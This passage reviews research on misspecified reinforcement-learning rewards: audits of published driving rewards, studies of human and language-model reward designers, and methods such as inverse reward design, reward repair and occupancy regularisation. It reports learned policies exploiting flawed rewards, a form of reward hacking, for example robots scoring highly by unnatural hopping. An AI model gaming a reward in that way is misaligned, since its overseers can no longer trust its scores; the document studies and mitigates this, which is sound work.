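These reward functions could therefore be just as wrong about real movements as about simulated ones. However, the researchers didn't run a trained policy on the robot, so the test can't show whether a policy would exploit the faults there. A score of 96.5% doesn't prove safety either, because people produced the recorded failures by remote control, and such recordings may include nothing like the behaviour that training finds. The reward function that led a simulated arm to fold and spin had been just as accurate on new comparisons.

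## Audits of published reward functions and studies of their designers

In most of the training experiments, researchers deliberately chose a faulty reward to study its effects, so the results don't show how often such faults occur in rewards that people intend to work. Knox and four colleagues looked for these faults in published driving rewards for their paper *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (posted in 2021 and published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023). They gathered 19 papers on driving by reinforcement learning, including every one they could find from a leading robotics or machine learning venue, and examined ten closely. They wrote to the authors when those ten papers left out details.

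They devised eight checks. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a fault, and one that fails any of the last four may have a fault.

| Check | What to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Extra reward for a way of driving, with no guarantee that it does no harm | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Preference order | Two drives that the reward ranks differently from people | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
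| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad habits in the trained car that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes the reward leaves out, such as passengers' comfort | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Double counting, such as a collision penalty and a repair penalty that both cover damage to the car | No count |
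| Trial and error | Designers who adjust the reward until the learner does well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | A paper that omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step or the conditions that end an attempt | 9 of 10 papers |

### Paying for a style of driving

Some of the 13 shaped rewards rewarded cars for overtaking or for keeping away from other vehicles. Others penalised them for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes, steering anywhere but straight ahead, or having the turn signal on. The behaviours these rewards encourage often accompany good driving, but each is sometimes wrong. For example, penalising every lane change encourages a car to stay in the lane beside a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

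Potential-based shaping would have left the best policy unchanged. Eight of the 13 papers were among the ten that Knox and colleagues examined closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or guaranteed that the best policy would stay the same. Only two acknowledged the shaping at all. One of them, about a racing game, reported that the car missed the best line partly because the reward encouraged it to stay in the middle of the track. This is the mild loophole in the table. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers had already noticed the spectacular loopholes and adjusted their rewards to remove them.

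### A crash or a parked car

The preference check needs two outcomes that nearly everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate both returns for only nine of the ten rewards, because a crash seemed impossible in the tenth task.

One of the nine came with the original CARLA simulator in 2017. At each step the car receives

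r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo,

where Δd is progress in metres, Δv is the change in speed in km/h, and Δc is the change in collision damage, which the audit describes as running from 0 to 1. The last two terms are changes in how much of the car is on the pavement and in the opposite lane. Suppose the route is 1 km long and the car gets up to 60 km/h, swerves fully into the other lane and wrecks itself at the halfway point. Its return is 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2, or about 501. The parked car gets 0.

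Wrecking the car reduces the reward by as much as losing 0.02 mm of progress. Even with a crash penalty of 500, crashing would still score 1 point higher.

A penalty that looks large can also be trivial next to the rest of the reward. Another of the nine rewards subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle, but it also adds the car's speed in km/h to the score ten times a second. At 60 km/h, the car recovers the 100 points in less than a fifth of a second. Even after a further penalty for a second spent in the opposite lane, the crashing car finishes with 16,900 points, while the parked car finishes with 0.

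Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return. One of the seven was for the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

A car trained on the CARLA reward will avoid the crash if it can, because a completed trip earns 1,003. The fault matters when the car can't drive well enough, because setting off still earns more than staying put. Knox and colleagues had to assume some of the speeds and route lengths, and they left out discounting, but the fault in the CARLA reward doesn't depend on these choices. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, the crash is still worth about 160.

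### How many crashes a reward allows

The two rewards that passed could still be far too tolerant of crashes. To measure this, suppose a car that sets off either arrives, with probability p, or crashes halfway. Driving and staying parked score the same when

G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the return. Rearranging gives

p/(1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrive) − G(parked)],

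which is the number of successful trips per crash at the break-even point. The trip that ends in the crash adds half a route, so

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length.

One of the two rewards is for crossing a junction. The car loses 0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. The crossing is about 20 metres long and takes 4 seconds, and an attempt times out after 20 seconds if the car stays put. The returns are therefore 0.8 for arriving, −10.1 for crashing halfway and −1 for staying put. Trying to cross has the same average return as staying put when the car makes 9.1/1.8, or about 5.06, successful crossings per crash. Including the half crossing before the crash, the car then travels (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 = 0.11 km per crash, so a car that hits something every 110 metres scores as well as one that never moves.

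The other reward, for driving through a crowd, breaks even at 1.02 km per crash. (The audit's appendix prints a return of −515.71 for the crash, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, and that is the value that leads to 1.02 km.)

Knox and colleagues took the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the extra risk from drunkenness. Even the stricter of the two rewards would favour driving at about 2,000 times that crash rate. The comparison is rough, because the human figures count only crashes reported to the police and some simulated collisions may be light bumps, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of about 2,000 to change the conclusion. The other seven rewards have no break-even point, because they favour driving even when a crash is certain.

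### The car that never moves

Small crash penalties are practical because beginners crash often, and a heavy penalty may teach them to stay parked before they learn to drive. Under the junction reward, a learner that crashes in half its attempts averages −4.65 by driving and −1 by staying put, so even a penalty of 10 discourages it from driving. To require the 829,000 km per reported crash that American drivers average, the penalty would have to be about 75 million, against a reward of 1 for getting across. A fair penalty might be lower because junctions are more dangerous than open road, but it would still be enormous.

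Knox and colleagues reply that the designer could start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or could make the leniency temporary. If the penalty were 1 instead of 10, the beginner would average −0.15 by driving and keep practising. The designer would then raise the penalty to its true value as the car improved. They add that a permanently lenient penalty suits a learner at only one level of skill, whereas the true reward is part of the task and shouldn't depend on how good the learner is.

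The argument about what the reward should be is sound, but Knox and colleagues didn't test whether the training would work, and they list this as future work. By the last stage, a car that met the required standard would crash at the junction only once in tens of millions of crossings, so it would very rarely receive the penalty that matters most.

To decide what the true penalty is, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms can be added without arbitrary weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which makes a one-in-a-million risk of death worth $11.60. Progress towards a destination is harder to value. If each kilometre of a trip has equal value, a service that always drops passengers off halfway is as good as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, but the researchers say they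 would much prefer the second for their own commutes.

### Driving rewards since the audit

Nobody seems to have repeated the audit on later papers, but reviews and individual examples suggest that the old habits persist. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that designers still tune weights by hand, with no intuitive guidelines for balancing different aims. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use CARLA and treats reward shaping as an ordinary design choice, like the choice of sensors.

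The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) sums terms for distance covered, speed, closeness to the lane's centre, and how the attempt ends. Rewarding speed and a central position is shaping, and the formula doesn't separate it from the true objective. A parked car scores zero, or slightly less if it is off-centre. The reward therefore ranks a parked car above one that crashes halfway along the route only if the crash penalty exceeds everything the second car scores before crashing. At 1 point per metre on a 1 km route, the penalty would have to exceed 500, even before counting the speed term.

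*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets a base penalty of 5 for a collision and a penalty of 3.5 for unnecessary idling. If the idling penalty applies at every step, two steps of idling add up to a penalty of 7, more than the base penalty for a collision. The car also gets 2.75 for braking when there is an obstacle ahead, which rewards a manoeuvre instead of its result.

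*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) rightly tries to make avoiding collisions outweigh every other aim, using a large collision penalty. Whether the penalty is large enough depends on the total reward the car can collect over a whole trip, as the penalty of 100 showed. Removing most of the shaping doesn't guarantee that safety comes first either. Under the simpler reward of Jaeger and colleagues, a car that crashes halfway still scores 49 points more than a parked one.

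### Thirty people and a hungry agent

All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues about their methods had written the reward as a weighted sum, then changed its weights or terms until they were satisfied with the trained car. This practice is also common outside driving. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

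Researchers studied trial-and-error reward design using a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can't eat while thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. The designer sets four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

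Booth and colleagues first tried 5,196 reward functions with one learning algorithm under different settings. For each setting, they ranked the reward functions by the true score the agents achieved. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. They also compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions, and the correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

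A reward that works well for one learner can therefore be a poor choice for another. The correlations probably exaggerate this somewhat, because each position in a ranking was based on about ten training runs, and chance would also change the order. But some differences were too large to be due to chance. One reward function, retested 1,000 times, scored at least four times as high with a discount factor of 0.8 as with 0.99. Changing the discount factor also changes what the agent maximises, however, so it doesn't test the learner alone.

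The researchers then gave 30 people an hour each to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. The participants came from four American research universities and had studied or used reinforcement learning; 17 were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 struggled with a grid of 36 squares, so the other 18 used a grid of 16.

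Participants in the study by Booth and colleagues wrote a reward for a game by setting four numbers. The researchers calculated the best policy for each final reward directly, so that they could check whether it described the right task without any errors from the learning algorithm. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the final rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners.

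One of the reward functions gave −1 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, 0.3 when it was only hungry, −0.35 when it was only thirsty, and 1 when it was neither. If the water is nine steps from the food, an agent with this reward function never eats, even though the ranking of the four conditions looks sensible. Even on a lucky trip, the agent earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way to the food, about 10 while it eats, and −9 on the way back, when it is hungry and thirsty again. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, whereas standing at the water and drinking forever earns about 0.3 per step.

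In comments during the session, 83% of participants reasoned by ranking the conditions according to how good they seemed, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. The same habit could explain some of the driving rewards. A penalty of 100 for a crash looks large beside a reward of 60 for one good step, but two good steps earn 120, which more than offsets the penalty.

Participants tried an average of 4.1 reward functions each, and 97% used shaping, although every available algorithm could have learned from the true score alone. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least when the food and water were close. The study reports that 15 of them (68%) overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings.

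Booth and colleagues arrived at the 68% by retesting each person's rewards with three standard algorithms and counting overfitting if any rejected reward beat the final one by 20,000 points under any of the three. That is a difference of four steps without hunger per attempt, over 5,000 attempts. The test didn't check whether the final reward had been better with the participant's own algorithm, so the 68% also includes people who simply chose badly. One participant, for example, rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031.

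Most participants were students who had an hour to work on a toy problem, so the percentages may not apply to professional teams. Those teams have more time, but they also have far more reward parameters to set, and nobody can check their choices by calculating the best policy for driving in a busy city.

### Scoring a reward against a person's rankings

Knox's crash test uses one pair of drives and gives a yes or no. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extended the idea to many pairs and a score between −1 and 1, which they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, the reward function ranks the same ones by return, and the coefficient measures how well the rankings agree:

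σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)].

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The measure is a version of Kendall's tau.

Muslimani and colleagues give a driving example in which the list can include gambles, such as a car that arrives 90% of the time and crashes the other 10%.

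| Outcome | Return | Reward's rank | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% arrives, 10% crashes | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The four outcomes make six pairs. The rankings agree on five and disagree on one, since the person would rather leave the car parked than take a 10% risk. There are no ties, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

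Calculating the coefficient requires neither training nor knowledge of the true reward. If attempts never end and share the same starting conditions, potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient, so this harmless guidance doesn't lower a reward's score.

The score depends on which trajectories are in the list. Raising the crash penalty to 100 lowers the gamble's return to −1 and raises the score to a perfect 1. But a gamble with a 1% chance of crashing would then return 8.9, well above staying parked, and most people would refuse that gamble too. The score also weights all disagreements equally. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, so a reward that misorders one pair scores 0.97, even if that pair is a crash and a parked car.

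Eleven practitioners tried the coefficient on Hungry Thirsty. They saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and then chose the reward function in each pair that fitted the ranking better. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. With the coefficient, their rating of the mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. They also took about half as long on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the measured times exclude producing the ranking.

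This was an easy test for the coefficient. The "expert" ranking came from the game's true score, so the coefficient nearly revealed the correct choice, and participants could do well by choosing the reward with the higher coefficient.

In a second, more realistic experiment in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 other practitioners to set all eight weights of a reward for the game Lunar Lander. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. All participants could see the return that their weights gave to each clip, and six also saw the coefficient.

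Agents trained on the rewards from those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five (p = 0.042). The standard errors are very large, at 18 and 20 percentage points. For five people, an average of 20% with a standard error of 20 points is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more of the five rewards had worked, their average would have doubled, so the result is encouraging but fragile. Tuning also remained slow. People changed the weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

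Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a program learn the reward from the expert's choices. The coefficient jumps whenever a pair changes order, so the program can't improve it in small steps. To fix this, they replaced each agreement or disagreement with tanh(α × the difference in return), a smooth curve between −1 and 1, where α sets the steepness. This also limits the effect of mistaken judgements. If the learned reward disagrees with a judgement by 10 points, the usual training method counts an error of about 10, but the new one never counts more than 2. In Lunar Lander and two robot tasks, the learned rewards did at least as well as those from the usual method, and in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7 they produced more distinct driving styles.

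### When a language model does the tuning

Systems such as Eureka use a language model to carry out the whole trial-and-error process of designing a reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) compares six such methods on four collections of simulated robot tasks with equal training budgets. One method, REvolve, did best overall, and the others were hard to tell apart. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the language model mainly adjusted the weights, much as human designers do.

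The researchers also tested 30 design choices, some from these methods and some of their own. Only four clearly helped: keeping the version of each policy that scored best on its own reward, summarising the feedback, ranking rewards by success at the task, and showing the language model its last four rounds. A method built from a few simple choices beat all six existing ones.

A better score didn't always mean better behaviour. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained robots and rated how fully each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 on Meta-World, where a robot arm does things like pressing buttons, but at only 0.36 on Assistax, a set of caregiving tasks, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. On HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.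 The researchers then wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these scored about as well.

The benchmarks' own rewards are at fault. People wrote them, and several of the methods use them to decide whether a new reward is an improvement. A more thorough search would only find more ways to exploit them. Two raters are too few to measure how common the problem is, and they agreed less about what looked natural (0.54) than about whether the robot had finished (0.83). But the hopping and rocking programs show that the scoring is wrong, even without the raters' judgments.

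Watching the robots isn't always enough either. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Force is hard to see in a video, so a person or an AI model judging the clip would also need the force measurement.

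## Experiments in correcting a flawed reward

Most designers who find a fault in their reward function edit it and train again, but the audits show that many faults remain. Several research groups have instead built methods that assume the written reward is partly wrong and still try to get good behaviour from it. Each method needs extra input, such as knowledge of what the designer intended, answers from people, or a policy that somebody already trusts.

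### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced IRD, which treats a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants. The method must be given the training situations, meaning those the designer had in mind when writing the reward.

Suppose that every reward is a weighted sum of known features. Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote and w a candidate for the true weights. The method first works out how a robot with the written reward would behave in the training situations, and records its average feature totals, φ̃. It then assumes that

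P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃).

The product w·φ̃ is the true return of that behaviour if w is correct. A designer is therefore more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the situations they considered. The number β sets how good the designer is at this. Bayes' rule turns the formula round to give a probability for each candidate:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the prior, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over every reward the designer might have written, with φ taken from the behaviour each would have produced. Without Z, the method would favour candidates that give all behaviour a high score. With β = 1, a candidate that adds 100 points to every trip, whatever the robot does, would seem e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as an otherwise identical one that doesn't. Dividing by Z cancels this factor.

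Z is hard to calculate because the designer could have written any of a huge or infinite number of rewards, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find out how it would have behaved. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the full sum with a random sample of possible rewards. The other sums over possible trajectories instead of rewards, which turns the problem into maximum entropy IRL. In effect, the robot plans with the written reward in the training situation, treats the result as β expert demonstrations, and infers a reward from them. A larger β represents more trust in the designer.

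### The lava tests

The experiments used Lavaland, a grid where a robot has to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also contained 5% lava, which the designer had never considered.

Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and the robot can take either an 8-step route that crosses two squares of lava or a 12-step route around them. The written reward gives no extra penalty for lava, so a robot that takes it literally crosses the lava. Now suppose the true extra reward for each lava square could be −10, 0 or 10, with equal prior probability. All three values produce the same behaviour on a map without lava, so the written reward can't distinguish them, and each keeps its prior probability of one third.

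A robot that minimises the average cost still crosses the lava, because the average extra cost is 0. The uncertainty matters only if the robot plans cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it choose the route that does best under the worst candidate. Crossing could cost 8 + 20 = 28, while the detour costs 12, so the robot takes the detour.

The experiments covered four versions of the problem. In the simplest, the robot had a feature for lava whose weight the designer had never needed to think about. In another, two sensors agreed about every kind of terrain in training, but at test time lava registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. The robot with IRD usually headed for a target that both sensors recognised. The last two versions had no lava feature, and the robot received 50 numbers for each square. The designer's reward used those numbers directly in one version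 and, in the other, the output of a program that classified each square as dirt, grass or target.

The experiments measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. IRD reliably avoided lava with simple features, and did about as well when the reward used the 50 numbers directly. Every method did much worse with the classifier, which could easily label a lava square as the target. IRD then used only the labels, which lacked the information that made lava look unusual.

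The researchers drew the written rewards at random for the simpler versions of these experiments and chose one themselves for the others, so no reward came from an outside designer. Their model also treats a designer's mistakes as random, but real mistakes can be systematic. For example, many participants in the study by Booth and colleagues seemed to overlook that rewards accumulate. IRD would treat the bad behaviour resulting from such a mistake as evidence of what the designer wanted.

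### A horn penalty written for the daytime

The same calculation works for the horn. Suppose the true penalty for a honk could be 1 or 6 by day and 1 or 6 at night, with all four combinations equally likely beforehand. The designer thinks only of the daytime encounter with the pedestrian looking at a phone, and writes a single penalty, either 1 or 6. A penalty of 1 makes the car honk in that encounter, and a penalty of 6 keeps it silent.

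If the true daytime penalty is 1, the reward is −2 for honking and −5 for silence, so with β = 1 the designer has a 95% chance of writing 1. If the true daytime penalty is 6, the reward for honking is −7, and the chance of writing 1 falls to 12%. When the car's reward function contains a 1, the probability that the true daytime penalty is 1 is therefore 89%. The probability for the night-time penalty stays at 50%.

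It is less clear what the car should do at night, given this uncertainty. The table shows the value of each action relative to a reference action, whose value is set to zero.

| Planning rule | Honking | Silence | Car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, compared with silence | +0.5 | 0 | Honks |
| Worst case, compared with silence | −2 | 0 | Stays silent |
| Worst case, compared with honking | 0 | −3 | Honks |

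The worst-case rule gives opposite answers depending on which action counts as zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this and tried several reference points in Lavaland. The average behaviour in the training situations worked best, but they expect the right choice to vary by task. With that reference point, the car in this example stays silent at night, accepting a 5% chance of hitting the pedestrian to avoid the risk of waking a household, so "cautious" planning isn't necessarily safe.

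Caution can also make a robot miss opportunities. The lava robot would go round the red squares even if they contained gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer about uncertain cases. A car can't stop to ask while a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb, but its developers could look for such cases and settle the night-time penalty beforehand.

IRD also requires knowing which situations the designer considered. If the car's inference wrongly included a similar encounter at night, the probability of a night-time penalty of 1 would rise from 50% to about 70%. Company records might list the test scenarios, but a designer may have looked at a scenario without thinking about the noise. If the car's reward has one feature for honks and none for the time of day, no candidate reward can treat night differently, so IRD can't represent uncertainty about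 whether the night-time penalty differs.

### A separate reward for each environment

If a reward is evidence only about the situations behind it, a designer could write several. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked people to write a separate reward for each environment, then combined them by multiplying the evidence:

P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w) × … × P(w̃_N | w).

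A designer could set the horn penalty to 1 for the daytime street and 6 for the night-time one. Under the same assumptions as before, the car would assign a probability of 89% to the daytime penalty being 1 and 95% to the night-time penalty being 6.

Thirty people recruited online tried the method on a grid world with five training environments, and 60 others tried it on a simulated robot arm that had to move past a person and a vase. They set the weights with sliders, once separately for each environment and once for all of them together. The researchers then measured regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, in new environments.

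Across the two studies, designing separately took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret. People also found it easier, and in the grid world their average rating for speed and ease rose from 2.35 to 5.49. Some of the improvement could have come from the inference instead of the separate designs, so Ratner and colleagues also applied IRD to the single rewards. This improved their results, but the separate rewards still did significantly better.

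In follow-up grid world experiments, the advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types, the trade-off was easy with either approach, and with all five, each separate problem was as complicated as the joint one. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, though regret was lower throughout. Over a broader set of problems, time fell by an average of 25.7% and regret by 43.6%.

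These results cover only part of a designer's job, because the participants saw the path the robot should take and had to find weights that reproduced it. A designer setting a horn penalty, for example, also has to decide when the car should honk.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

IRD gets no new information about lava or night-time streets after the designer has finished. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that asks people for it. The method keeps the written reward and learns a correction g, so that

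new reward = written reward + g.

It also needs a reference policy, such as an older controller or one trained to imitate human drivers. In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward, pairs that policy's trajectories with the reference policy's, and collects a preference between the two trajectories in each pair. It then uses these preferences to update g.

In the earlier example, cars stop on a ramp because their reward is the average speed of traffic. Stopping scored 26.6 and merging scored 24.5. A person prefers merging, so g has to shift the difference by more than 2.1 in favour of merging. It could raise the score for merging or lower the score for stopping, and the comparison alone doesn't determine which. The method is biased towards lowering the score of the worse trajectory, since many faulty rewards score something bad too highly. Where the written reward already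 ranks a pair correctly, the method is biased towards leaving both scores unchanged. Both biases weaken over time, in case they are wrong.

The researchers tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. They compared it with other methods, including learning a reward from comparisons alone and learning a correction without these special rules. After two updates, the repaired reward led to much better policies than any other method in three of the tasks, but in traffic it only matched learning from scratch. By the end, it did at least as well as every other method on all four tasks, though in traffic it never had a statistically significant lead over all of the other methods. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

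Both parts of the method mattered. Fitting the comparisons in the usual way produced worse and less stable policies. Another method also learned a correction to the reward, but it compared the agent's own trajectories with one another. It often failed even after many comparisons, presumably because comparing two trajectories in which the ramp is blocked provides little information about merging.

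The repair method matched or beat its rivals even when the reference policy was random. However, the theoretical guarantee is only that the final policy will be at least as good as the reference policy, so it is nearly worthless when the reference policy is random. The guarantee also requires error-free comparisons, but those in the experiments contained random errors.

A computer generated all the comparisons from the true reward, so the experiments don't test whether people can judge these trajectories. A rater whose video showed only the highway would prefer the trajectory in which the ramp is blocked, because the traffic moves faster. The program would count the written reward as correct on this pair, and so would tend to preserve the fault. People also have to see the relevant situations. If the simulator contains no streets at night, comparisons can't correct the night-time penalty.

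Even a successful repair may not last. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues leave the reward as it is and limit how far the agent can move from a base policy that somebody trusts. Their method is called occupancy-regularised policy optimisation, or ORPO. It assumes that the proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and maximises

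J(π, R̃) − λ√χ²,

where J(π, R̃) is the proxy return and χ² is, as before, the new policy's departure from the base policy. Their theory suggests λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation and r is the correlation, so a weaker correlation calls for a larger penalty.

To estimate χ², the program trains a second neural network, the discriminator, to tell which of the two policies a situation came from. The agent loses reward for entering situations that the discriminator easily identifies as coming from the new policy.

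A common alternative penalises unusual actions instead of unusual situations, so it can miss gradual changes. For example, a controller that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes its actions, but the patient's blood glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. Action penalties also usually use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows slowly. If a situation becomes 100 times as common as it was under the base policy, the Kullback–Leibler divergence adds a penalty of about 4.6, while χ² adds about 100.

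The table gives the true reward in four tasks, as the median of five training runs. Higher is better, so −1 is better than −2.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Trained on proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| With penalty on unusual actions (Kullback–Leibler) | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
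| With penalty on unusual situations and actions (χ²) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

In every task, training on the proxy reward alone produced a policy much worse than the base policy, but adding the χ² penalty produced one better than the base policy. In the traffic and insulin tasks, training with the penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11%, perhaps because a much better policy would have to do things that the base policy rarely does.

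These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty sizes and reported the one with the highest true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose the penalty size this way.

The method also requires a base policy that includes the behaviour the designer wants. If the trusted driver never uses the horn, χ² becomes infinite as soon as the car honks, so the car stays silent in front of the pedestrian with the phone. A dangerous base policy is also a poor one to stay close to. Tests of reward repair compared it with the best versions of this penalty, and repair did at least as well in every task. The researchers suggest that their reference policies were too weak for the penalty to work.

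### Preparing for the worst reward

ORPO optimises one proxy with an added penalty, whereas Liu and colleagues (2026) consider every reward function that has the same assumed correlation with the proxy, and look for the policy with the best worst-case result across them.

The motorway example, in which ordinary drivers keep gaps of 1, 2 and 3 seconds equally often, shows how this works. Suppose the designer knows the average and spread of the true reward and its correlation of 0.94 with the proxy, which is the size of the gap, but not the reward itself. Only two reward functions fit:

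| Gap | First possibility (the true reward) | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | −6 | −5 |
| 2 seconds | −2 | −4 |
| 3 seconds | −1 | 0 |

A car that always keeps a 2-second gap might average −4, while one that always keeps a 3-second gap can do no worse than −1, so the method chooses 3 seconds. It also rules out stopping in the lane, because the correlation puts no limit on how bad that could be.

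With many situations, the number of possible rewards is infinite, but Liu and colleagues found a formula for the worst one. If the proxy is rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the program maximises

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²),

where P is the new policy's average proxy reward. Subtracting P² means that the agent isn't penalised for the part of its departure that directly raises the proxy.

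A second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This allows fewer possible rewards, so the method is less pessimistic, and it shows which weights would hurt the policy most. An engineer could use those weights to find weak points in the written reward.

Liu and colleagues tested the first version on the same four control tasks and a language model, and the second on all the control tasks except insulin. Both had better worst-case scores than ORPO, which is unsurprising because they train on that score, and their true rewards were competitive with ORPO's. For a fairer test, they drew 1,000 possible sets of feature weights at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks. The first version had the highest average and the lowest variance across a wide range of correlations. The second version lost some of its advantage when the true reward used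 features missing from its list.

Some of ORPO's weakness arose because its discriminator had too little training to recognise unusual situations, so the agent still visited places that the reference policy never went. Training the discriminator more reduced this considerably. The worst-case scores leave out trajectories that contain such situations, and Liu and colleagues separately report how common they were. The scores therefore don't measure how bad the behaviour was where the correlation gives no protection.

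The designer also has to choose r. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin, but they say nobody has a principled way to choose it. On the motorway, a designer who assumed 0.3 instead of 0.94 would get a car that hedges by keeping a 2-second gap a third of the time. Its true reward would improve on ordinary driving by 1.67 instead of 2, so the extra caution reduces the improvement only slightly here. Assuming too high a correlation is worse, because the method may then exclude the true reward, and its guarantee would no longer apply.

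### Discounting uncertain reward

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, does without a trusted policy and looks for signs that a reward is unreliable. The agent scores each action by

score = μ / [1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)],

where μ is the action's average estimated value. The term σₘ is the disagreement among several value estimates that the agent learns in parallel, and σₕ is the disagreement among people who rate the action. The other three numbers set how much disagreement counts.

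The paper usually sets λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5. Suppose the value estimates agree that an action is worth 4, but the raters' scores have a standard deviation of 1.25. The action's score then falls to 4/2.25, or about 1.8, so the agent would prefer a safer action worth 2.

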